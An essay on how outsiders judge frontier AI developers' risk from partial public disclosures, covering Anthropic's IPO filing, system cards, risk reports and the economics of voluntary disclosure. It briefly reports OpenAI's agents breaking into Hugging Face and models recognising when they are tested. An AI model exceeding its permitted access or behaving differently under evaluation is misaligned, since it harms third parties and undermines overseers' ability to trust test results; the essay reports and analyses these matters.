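# How Outside Observers Judge Frontier AI Developers' Risk from Partial Public Disclosures

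## What outsiders can and cannot see

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Outside observers, chiefly investors, regulators and journalists, must judge how risky these companies are without access to their internal records. They rely mostly on documents that the developers write about themselves, including reports of model test results, policies for dangerous capabilities, stock market filings and statements after accidents. Some of these documents expose the company to legal penalties if they are false, while others carry little such risk. Much of what an observer would want to know does not appear in any public document.

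Anthropic's 2026 stock-market listing shows the difficulty. On 26 October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as a company must before it sells shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares less than four weeks later.

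Someone who read the filing in October could have concluded that Anthropic sincerely believes its own line of work might end in disaster. They might also have inferred only that its lawyers wanted the sentence on record, since a company selling shares has to list the risks and a buyer who loses money may sue over one it left out. Or they could have decided that the danger is real but has little bearing on what a share will earn.

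The wording of Anthropic's IPO filing does not settle whether its warning about AI is more than standard legal language. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic tied the danger to systems that lack safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them run with a high degree of autonomy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company also wrote that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised the concern, a detail that a standard warning would not need. But the company added that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", a line quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that is typical of share offerings. Anthropic does not quantify the danger in any of these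 statements.

### Two senses of risk

Shareholder risk is the chance and size of losses to the company's owners. Third-party risk is the chance and size of harm to anyone else, including customers, bystanders and, in the extreme case, everybody. A developer can pose a high risk of one kind and a low risk of the other.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, compares Anthropic's shares with its bonds. A bond pays a fixed sum, and the company must pay bondholders before shareholders. Ordinary trouble therefore hurts the shares first and the bonds less, so a trader can learn something about the chance of such trouble by comparing the two prices. But if Anthropic's AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically", so the comparison reveals nothing about that risk, even though third parties could hardly face a greater one. An investor who put the chance of that outcome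 at one in twenty would also have no financial reason to move into another asset, because no other asset would pay out either.

Most harms are less extreme than that, and owners bear some of the cost through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. Insurance may not cover that cost, since Anthropic conceded in the S-1 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Shareholders can also lose money over harm that their company had no part in. In a passage that Mint printed, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any developer's model could bring a backlash against all of them.

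Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing treats every harm as a possible cost to Anthropic and does not count the harm its products could do to other people. He wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". His description of the filing seems right, but it is less damning than it sounds, since securities law requires companies to disclose risks to the investment and Anthropic did so. The harms he finds missing are also an odd fit, since they include a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged someone in the Netherlands and a Kenyan moderator's traumatic work labelling toxic content, neither of which involved an Anthropic product. His better point is that harms to outsiders today may become costs to shareholders later, so long-term investors have a selfish reason to want them counted.

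An investor has to decide at what price the shares are worth buying or selling. A regulator has to decide whether to intervene. The SEC would do so on behalf of shareholders, and a safety regulator on behalf of the wider public. A journalist has to decide what story the evidence supports.

### The documents and their legal standing

Three kinds of document cover the models themselves. A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on a model's tests, capabilities and safeguards, usually published with the model. A safety framework is a standing policy that states which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. A risk report is a periodic argument, with evidence, about how much risk the developer's models pose. The table lists these alongside the other documents that outsiders use to learn about a developer.

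| Document | Who writes it | Who may read it | Is it compulsory? | Does anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Anyone | Voluntary at first; some laws now require parts of it | Not as a rule; some developers invite outside testers |
| Safety framework | The developer | Anyone | Voluntary at first; some laws now require one | Mostly the developer itself |
| Risk report | The developer | Anyone, though the developer may black out passages | Mostly voluntary | Outside reviewers, if the developer lets them in |
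| Securities filing, such as an S-1 or an annual report | The company, with its lawyers and banks | Anyone | Yes, for a company that sells shares to the public | SEC staff may review the disclosures; accountants audit the yearly accounts |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The developer | The agency | Depends on the law or procedure | The agency, as far as its staff and powers allow |
| Incident statement | The developer, sometimes the victim | Anyone | Seldom, though a listed company may have to disclose an incident that matters to investors | Victims, journalists and sometimes outside investigators |
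| Leak or resignation letter | A present or former employee | Anyone, once it is out | No | A journalist, if anyone |

The document about shareholder risk carries the strongest legal duty. Anthropic cannot sell the shares until its registration statement becomes effective, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*. Developers had no equally firm duty when they began to publish documents about third-party risk. As of November 2025, Congress had not passed a law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. California, New York and the European Union have now passed laws with reporting duties, but these laws developed around documents whose form and content the developers had already chosen.

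When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put the model under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, called for these protections once a model could substantially help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* that the new model had done better than its predecessors in internal tests of how well it advised novices. He said Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, but he did not claim that it was. Outsiders therefore learned what Anthropic had decided and why, and they could hold the company to its published policy, but they could not tell how close the decision had been. TIME also pointed out that Anthropic was free to change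 the policy and judged its own compliance.

Developers have a large say in outside checks on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments (examinations by a body that the developer does not control) use only public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and the publication of its results. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which carry out such assessments, so they have a professional interest in more of them but also know the contracts at first hand.

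A government agency may see more than the public does, or see it sooner. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. The announcement did not include a price, a number of shares or any information about risk. SEC staff had access to the developing document for nearly five months before investors and journalists first saw it on 26 October, 24 days before trading began. SEC procedure limits this secrecy. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, by the software vendor AllMind, a company must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it pitches the shares to investors. SEC staff read the drafts to check whether the disclosure meets the rules. They do not test models, and their review is not an endorsement of the company's safety claims or its shares.

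Filing to offer shares can also make a company say less elsewhere. When the Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about its filing, the company declined to answer, citing the "quiet period", the restrictions on what a company may say publicly while it is offering shares. During those weeks, journalists had more text to read than ever before but fewer people they could ask about it.

Incident statements and leaks are less orderly. A developer can choose when to publish an incident statement and how much detail to give, unless a law or a victim forces it to disclose more. Leaks are appealing because the company has not approved them, but readers often cannot judge the source. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes an unusually open example. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, and on the day the company's shares began trading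 he stood outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI. A resignation like his is evidence that someone with inside knowledge was alarmed enough to leave, but it does not let outsiders check whether the alarm was justified. Colleagues who saw the same things and stayed are also evidence, though they seldom explain their decision publicly.

### Which developers are on the stock market

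Most of the compulsory documents exist only for developers with public shareholders. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have been listed for many years. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

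An AI developer that is part of a larger listed company is less exposed to outside scrutiny than one that is itself listed. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX report to investors on their whole business, including advertising or rockets, so a fact that would matter a great deal to the owners of a company that only makes AI models may look small relative to the parent's total. Anthropic has no such parent, so its filings are about the developer itself.

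OpenAI was still not a public company in early December 2026. It had filed confidentially with the SEC in June but had set no date for a listing, according to *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a 5 December report by the Turkish broadcaster NTV. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put off the listing in September. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) and *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) both report that he gave safety as the reason. WGCU places the decision after an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, an open-source software platform. The delay kept OpenAI's own list of risks out of public view when outsiders had most reason to read it.

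The difference shows up even in revenue figures. Anthropic reported $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 in an updated S-1, Moran writes, and a company that misstates such a figure in a registration statement can be sued by buyers of its shares. For OpenAI, the public had to rely on Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), in which unnamed people familiar with the matter put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. The two figures also measure different things, since Anthropic's is money earned over a period, while OpenAI's is a projection that combines active subscriptions with a year's worth of recent usage.

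### What usually stays inside

Some secrecy is legitimate. Publishing a full account of how a model helped a tester with a pathogen, or of the weak points in a company's network, would itself increase the risk to third parties. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential, but they object that outsiders must then rely on the developer's word for what the details show.

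Unreleased models are the largest gap in what outsiders can see. Because a system card usually appears with a release, a model that is still in training, or that the developer has decided not to sell, may have none. Developers also use models inside the company, often before the public can use them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine this internal deployment because it can do harm even when a model has no outside customers. Anthropic told investors that it uses AI in its own research and that models might come to advance faster than it can evaluate them. But outsiders have no regular way to learn which model is doing this work, what permissions it has, or who is monitoring it.

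Failed tests are harder for outsiders to see than passed ones. A developer may run an evaluation many times, with different instructions and safeguards, and then publish one figure. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of the test, whether the result holds outside them, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A reader who sees that a model refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests would want to know how many times the developer had run the test before getting that result.

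Near misses, events that could have caused harm but happened not to, are also hard for outsiders to see because they leave no victim. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed a party outside OpenAI, and by November the state of California had sued over it. If an agent tries something similar and an engineer stops it before it leaves the company's network, the only witnesses may be employees and the only record may be an internal log. Other industries learn much of what they know about rare disasters from near misses. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to report safety incidents and let third-party auditors scrutinise them, which suggests he did not think existing practice was enough.

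Safety budgets are also mostly invisible. CBS News reported in November 2025 that about 60 research teams at Anthropic were working on threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI. That count doesn't show how many people the teams have, how much computing power they get or what share of the company's spending they account for. Computing power is probably the most informative of these, because safety tests compete for it with training new models and serving paying customers.

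Outsiders have difficulty judging a developer's safety promises without its internal records. When trading opened on 19 November, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe, and that it would not give in to business pressure. thezvi's earlier impression from the S-1 was that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. To judge which is closer to the truth, an outsider would need the training schedule, the division of computing power and a record of launches the company delayed at its own expense. Anthropic has no general duty to publish any of these.

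## What silence tells a careful reader

An outside observer who finds a gap in a developer's documents has to judge whether the developer has bad news, no news, or good news that it has some reason to withhold. Economists study this problem as voluntary disclosure, where a company can choose whether to publish information. They wrote mainly about sellers of goods and managers of companies, so they considered losses to buyers and shareholders. The same reasoning applies to third-party risk if the hidden quality is how safe a developer's models are for everyone else.

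### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the central result with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be silent or vague but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by saying that there were at least three. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A seller who foresees this might as well state the number.

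Economists call this result unraveling, because silence stops being worthwhile for the best developers first and then for each group below them. Suppose a developer's safety can lie anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. Each developer knows its own value and wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. If every developer kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once they do, the silent ones average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. The average among the rest drops to 0.125, and so on, until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

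Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can only take in some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst item reported. Readers of system cards are in a similar position, since they could not absorb every test a developer runs. If a card gives ten results from forty comparable tests, a sceptical reader should assume that the other thirty were no better than the worst of the ten. This inference requires the reader to know that there were forty tests and that they are comparable. A reader can infer little about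 a missing result on biological weapons from a good result on cyberattacks.

Vague statements warrant the same suspicion. A developer might say only that a new model is below the danger threshold in its safety framework, which could be true of a harmless model or one that nearly reached the threshold. By Grossman's reasoning, readers should assume the model nearly reached it, because a developer with a comfortable margin would have gained by stating the margin.

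Few real companies disclose everything, so some of the assumptions behind unraveling must usually fail. Unraveling requires that outsiders know the company has the information, that publishing it is free, and that the company can't lie. It also requires that readers are sceptical and that everyone agrees on what counts as good news.

Grossman limited the ban on lying in his argument to claims that a third party can easily check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not qualify, because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. A developer's claim to have strong safeguards has the same problem. A claim that a model refused 99 of 100 listed requests is easier to check, provided that someone outside the company can get access to the list and the model. Some facts also take too long to explain. Grossman remarked that a patient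 might need four years of medical training to understand a doctor's contribution to ulcer research, and an investor reading the results of a biosecurity test may not be much better placed.

Grossman showed that a warranty can signal quality when buyers cannot check it themselves. A carmaker may be unable to prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. Warranties are a much weaker remedy for third-party risk. The people an AI model harms may never have bought anything from the developer, and no company can pay out more than it has, so a warranty would cover the smallest share of the losses in the worst catastrophes.

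### When the developer may not know

Milgrom acknowledged that he had in effect assumed the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested relaxing this assumption but did not do so. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. As Smith explains in the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Dye's answer was that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that. Investors cannot tell this manager from one with bad news. As far as anyone can tell, a manager who knows nothing runs an average company, so a manager with bad news gets a better share price by keeping quiet too.

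The safety scale from 0 to 1 shows how much bad news this can hide. Call the developer's safety v, and suppose that the developer knows v with probability p. It publishes if v is above some threshold t and otherwise keeps quiet. Silent developers are then a mixture. A fraction 1 − p of all developers know nothing, and their average safety is 1/2. A further fraction pt know that they are below t, and their average is t/2. Outsiders cannot separate the two, so their estimate of a silent developer's safety is the weighted average:

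estimate = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing, which earns it an estimate of t, and by keeping quiet. Setting the estimate equal to t and rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is the threshold:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that the developer knows (p) | Threshold, and outsiders' estimate of a silent developer (t) | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding bad news |
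|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A developer can withhold more bad news when outsiders find it more plausible that it doesn't know how safe its models are. If they think there is a 50% chance that it knows, it can keep quiet about any result in the bottom 41% of the range. If they are 99% sure that it knows, it can hide only the bottom 9%. Silence also becomes rarer and more suspicious as this probability rises. Most silent developers really do not know when it is 50%, but nine in ten are hiding something when it is 99%.

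Outsiders who reason this way are right on average but can be badly wrong about a particular developer. At p = 0.9, they rate every silent developer 0.24. Those that know nothing average 0.5, so outsiders underrate them. Those with something to hide average 0.12, and outsiders give even one at 0.01 the same 0.24. An investor who owns shares in many companies can tolerate errors that cancel out, but the errors matter more to a safety regulator, because people harmed by the worst developer don't benefit if another is safer than it looked.

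The value of p varies from fact to fact, so for each gap a reader should ask how likely the developer is to know the answer. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, observed that managers learn about their own companies by reading and drafting budgets. A developer almost certainly knows how much computing power its safety teams receive, how many incidents its staff have logged, and whether anyone ran a particular test. Silence about these facts falls close to the bottom row of the table.

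A developer's claim not to know is much more believable when the question is whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, or whether it would behave as well in use as it did in a test. The tests are immature, and some models can recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). When Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, it was probably uncertain, but another developer with a worse result could have used the same words.

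Developers also have some control over p, which Dye's analysis, as Smith presents it, takes as given. A company that never runs a test can truthfully say it does not know the result. Once a test is cheap and standard, though, outsiders can treat not running it as a choice and be nearly as suspicious of that as of a hidden result. Better tests would therefore help outsiders even if no law required developers to publish the results. If they raised p from 0.5 to 0.9, the range of results a developer could hide would shrink from 41% to 24%.

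The developer that publishes most is not necessarily the safest. Smith points out that, under common statistical assumptions, a company's expected quality does not affect how likely it is to disclose. If outsiders already believe one developer is safer than another, they will also think better of it when it stays silent, so it has no more reason than the other to publish an ordinary result. A developer that publishes more may have had better results than outsiders expected, or it may test more.

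A company's response to bad news can reveal that it already had information it hadn't published. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered the case where investors learn bad news from another source and managers then publish information showing that matters are less bad than feared. Investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. Suppose that the victim of a break-in blames a developer's AI agent, and the developer responds the next day with months-old test results suggesting that the agent could not have done much more damage. The results are reassuring about the break-in, but they also show that the developer withheld them for months, so outsiders should be less willing to believe that it lacks information about other things.

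The timing of a disclosure can matter even without an accident. *Not Only What But also When* extends the analysis to managers who can choose when to disclose, and finds that investors interpret later disclosures more favourably. It also predicts that managers who care more about the short-term share price, such as those about to issue shares, are more likely to disclose early. A developer preparing to list would then have good reason to publish favourable safety results promptly, and outsiders would have some reason to think worse of it if none appeared, although the quiet period around a listing could also explain the silence innocently.

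### When publishing has a price

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure but kept the assumption that everyone knows the company is informed. In Smith's simplified version, the company publishes only if its true value minus the cost c is at least what investors would assume if it stayed silent. On the safety scale, developers below a threshold t stay silent and average t/2, so t − c = t/2 and t = 2c. A cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth of developers quiet, a cost of 0.25 keeps half quiet, and at 0.5 or above nobody publishes.

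In Dye's case, every developer that hides a result is worse than outsiders think. When disclosure has a cost, c, some are better than outsiders think. If c is 0.1, outsiders rate silent developers at 0.1. A developer at 0.15 still stays silent, because publishing would leave it with only 0.05 after the cost.

Disclosure may harm AI developers by giving a trade secret to a competitor or revealing a technique to an attacker. Ordinary companies also act as if disclosure would harm them. Smith cites research showing that they often redact contracts they have to file with the SEC, and that managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and times. A redaction at least shows that the information exists. When a developer blacks out a passage in a risk report, outsiders can set aside the possibility that it knows nothing and ask whether the potential harm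 from publishing justifies the redaction.

Smith notes that Verrecchia's approach is often criticized for assuming that the cost of disclosure does not depend on what the company has found. This criticism is strong for dangerous capabilities, because details of a model's success with a pathogen would help an attacker far more than details of its failure. The security argument for secrecy is therefore strongest where the risk to third parties is highest. A careful reader can agree that the details should stay secret and still suspect that the result was not reassuring. Security is a weaker reason for withholding the overall result, because a developer can usually say how well a model did without explaining how it did it.

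Trade secrets are less revealing, since a developer may want to protect a valuable training method whether or not its models are safe. Shareholders could also lose money if a competitor copied the method. Outsiders who see only a blacked-out passage may be unable to tell whether the developer was protecting the public or its own profits. A developer can make this a little easier by giving the category of its reason for each redaction.

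Silence about capability results is also hard to interpret because investors and safety regulators may disagree about which results are good news. Evidence that a model is very good at finding flaws in software could raise a developer's share price and also lead a regulator to restrict the model. Smith describes a 1990 paper by Alfred Wagenhofer in which favourable news about a company makes another party more likely to take an action that hurts the company. In some equilibria, the company publishes only middling results. A developer in this position might stay silent about either an extremely capable model or a disappointing one, so a reader could not tell from silence alone which it had.

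A developer that publishes an alarming test result may attract hostile headlines, lawsuits or a government inquiry, while a competitor that published nothing escapes them. If outsiders penalise the candid developer more than the silent one, they give other developers a reason to keep quiet. To avoid this, outsiders have to estimate what the silent developer's result would probably have been.

Smith points out that disclosure does not change a company's price on average in these analyses, because investors who reason correctly are right on average either way. Any cost of disclosure is therefore a pure loss to the company, so before it knows its results, it would prefer to commit to publishing nothing. The public might still be better off if it published. AI developers could thus all be content to stay silent, leaving third parties worse informed.

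Companies still publish bad news more often than this reasoning implies. Smith reports that Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic estimated such models on earnings forecasts and found that the models could not explain the number of forecasts that contained bad news. The models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, but managers may also want a reputation for openness or fear that investors will sue them for keeping quiet. AI developers have volunteered unflattering information too, as Anthropic did about Claude Opus 4. A developer's record of publishing bad results is a reason to be less suspicious of its remaining silences, although it could build such a record by admitting only minor problems.

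### When readers are not sceptical enough

Unraveling depends on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence, even when a company plainly has the information and could publish it at no cost. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do so. In their experiment, a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not revealed. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they themselves believed.

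Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the complete unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom derived did not occur. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. Senders' expectations of receivers were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld. This suggests that senders withheld bad news because they correctly expected some receivers to miss it, rather than because they misunderstood the game.

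A small calculation on the safety scale suggests how much difference such readers could make. Suppose that every developer knows its safety and can publish it for free, but a share n of readers ignore silence and still assume 0.5. The other readers correctly put silent developers at t/2, where t is the threshold below which developers stay silent. If developers care about readers' average opinion of them, the threshold satisfies t = n/2 + (1 − n)t/2, which gives t = n/(1 + n). If one reader in ten is naive, developers can hide the bottom 9% of results, as much as in Dye's case when there is a 1% chance that they know nothing. If half of readers are naive, they can hide the bottom third. Naive readers also make outside opinion too favorable on average, since silent developers get an average rating of t but have an average safety of t/2.

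Professional investors have more practice at this than most people who take part in experiments, and more money at stake, so they may be less credulous. But omissions are harder for them to notice. A receiver in a simple game can see that the sender has disclosed nothing, while someone reading a long system card has to know which tests a developer might have run before noticing that one is missing. Journalists on a deadline will also tend to write about what the card includes. Comparing several developers' cards helps, because when one developer publishes a result, readers have a reason to ask the others for theirs.

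The receivers in the experiment were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback". Investors get regular feedback on some kinds of silence. If a company says nothing about weak sales, its next quarterly accounts will usually reveal them, and investors can learn to be more suspicious. Readers judging third-party risk get far less feedback. A reader who draws no conclusion from a missing biosecurity result may never find out what the result was, and several years without a disaster would not show that the result was good.

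## What a system card or risk report can establish

System cards and risk reports mainly cover third-party risk. To reach a conclusion, the developer usually runs a test, gets a score, compares the score with a threshold and then makes a claim about risk. The claim can be wrong even if every number is accurate, because each step involves choices that outsiders can only partly check.

### From a test to a claim about risk

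A test shows what a model did under certain conditions, but the risk depends on what a determined user could get it to do. Testers try to draw out the model's full abilities by giving it good instructions, enough time and the right tools, a process called elicitation. If they do this badly, the model looks safer than it is. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model was weak at deception on complex tasks, but said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities.

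Outsiders can sometimes spot signs of weak elicitation in the developer's own account. Anthropic attributed some of Claude Opus 5's failures in biology to the model spending too long checking its work and misjudging the size of tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi replied that no smart user would let the model sit idle for eight hours of a $10,000 study without stepping in or trying again. The objection is fair because the danger comes from a person working with the model. But he could not rerun the study with better supervision, so he could show only that the result was uncertain.

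Readers also need to know whether the developer tested the model without safety training, with it, or with extra filters that block dangerous requests. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, testers ran the model as an agent without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. They also used a variant with reduced safety training to measure how well it could run a covert influence campaign. These tests suggest what could happen if someone got around the safeguards, but they don't show how often an ordinary customer could get around them.

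The developer usually sets the threshold too, and can change it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Such revisions may well be improvements, because developers wrote their first thresholds before anyone had much experience of testing for these dangers. But a reader who sees one model below the threshold in February and another below it in September has to check that the threshold was the same.

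Small changes of wording can also matter. Days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it changed a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to cover "all future frontier models". It explained in a changelog that this was the commitment's original wording. Someone who had read only the first version would have expected the commitment to cover more models.

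A threshold is also of little use once models do so well on the tests that their scores no longer distinguish them. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out that this model had reached the next danger level for autonomous research, so it relied on a survey of its employees. The employees probably knew better than anyone how much of their work the model could do, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it, and outsiders could not question them.

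Developers often state their final claim about risk in words rather than numbers. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. These words rank the risks, but a reader cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in 100 or one in 100,000.

For each risk, Anthropic assesses how much its own models add to the risk from other developers' models, and how large the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk could be small simply because competitors already offer something just as dangerous, so it would be a poor guide to whether the industry as a whole is safe.

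### Claude Opus 5.5, claim by claim

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The summary of its system card covers weapons, AI research, cyberattacks and misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer did not intend). Some of the summary's claims require much more trust than others.

Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to new ones. In February it had described the CB-1 danger as individuals or small groups with limited resources gaining access to such weapons, and the CB-2 danger as better-resourced teams causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Outsiders need little proof of the CB-1 finding, because a mistake would mainly lead to unnecessary safeguards. They should examine the CB-2 finding more closely, because a mistake there could leave a very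 dangerous model on sale with too little protection.

Anthropic argued that Opus 5.5 falls below the CB-2 threshold by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model it had also placed below that threshold. It wrote that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. This leaves open whether Opus 5.5 improved on the others, and readers have to trust the earlier judgement before accepting the new one. Such comparisons can also hide gradual progress. If each of five successive models is 10% better than the one before, the last is 61% better than the model the developer started from, although no single step looked large.

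Anthropic reported that the model was far from replacing its scientists and engineers in AI research. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Only Anthropic has the records needed to check this. The company added that external testing had produced consistent findings, which is true, but readers could easily infer too much from it.

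METR (2026), one of the outside testers, had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks to test its capabilities. One was a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, or would now do so. It did not set out to check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR's work supports the claim about research but not the rest of the card.

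The doubling test may also surprise readers who know that Anthropic reported an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used an earlier model, Mythos Preview (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Both figures could be right. If AI makes a share s of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s + s/4), which reaches 2 only when s is two-thirds. Researchers who spend much of their time waiting for computing power could be far more productive without doubling the pace of development.

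Anthropic's August report rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in the February report. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic said that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and that it was less confident than before that its models were below the threshold.

The card's rating of misalignment risk, also "low", comes from the August report too. That report appeared before Opus 5.5 and focused on Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2, so readers have to accept both the older assessment and Anthropic's view that the new model did not change it. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in July, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It noted that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic raised its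 misalignment risk rating in August, so a conclusion based on an earlier model may soon be out of date.

Anthropic wrote that it saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop new offensive cyber capabilities, and that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The strength of these statements depends on how hard people looked. Outsiders can check the safeguards more easily than the capabilities, because customers notice when a product refuses their requests. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports that Anthropic automatically sends many cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, a change that users can see for themselves.

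The card includes some unflattering results. In security tests without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model Anthropic evaluated. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. These results are easier to believe than the favourable ones because Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate its model's weaknesses.

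### Why OpenAI's ratings do not line up

Customers can compare Opus 5.5 directly with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on some measures of ability, but they cannot compare the two companies' safety ratings in the same way. Mynavi News reports that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and Astra 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex command-line tasks, and that Astra did better on a business automation benchmark.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, uses capability thresholds, including one called Critical, to describe what a model could do. Anthropic's "low" rating describes the risk that remains after accounting for both the model's abilities and the company's safeguards. The two labels can't be compared directly, because a model could have a critical capability and still pose a low risk if its safeguards were strong enough.

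The thresholds for AI research differ too. METR judged that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and also concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Anthropic's test is whether AI has doubled the company's pace of development. AI could double that pace while people still made the main decisions, so a model could meet Anthropic's test but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

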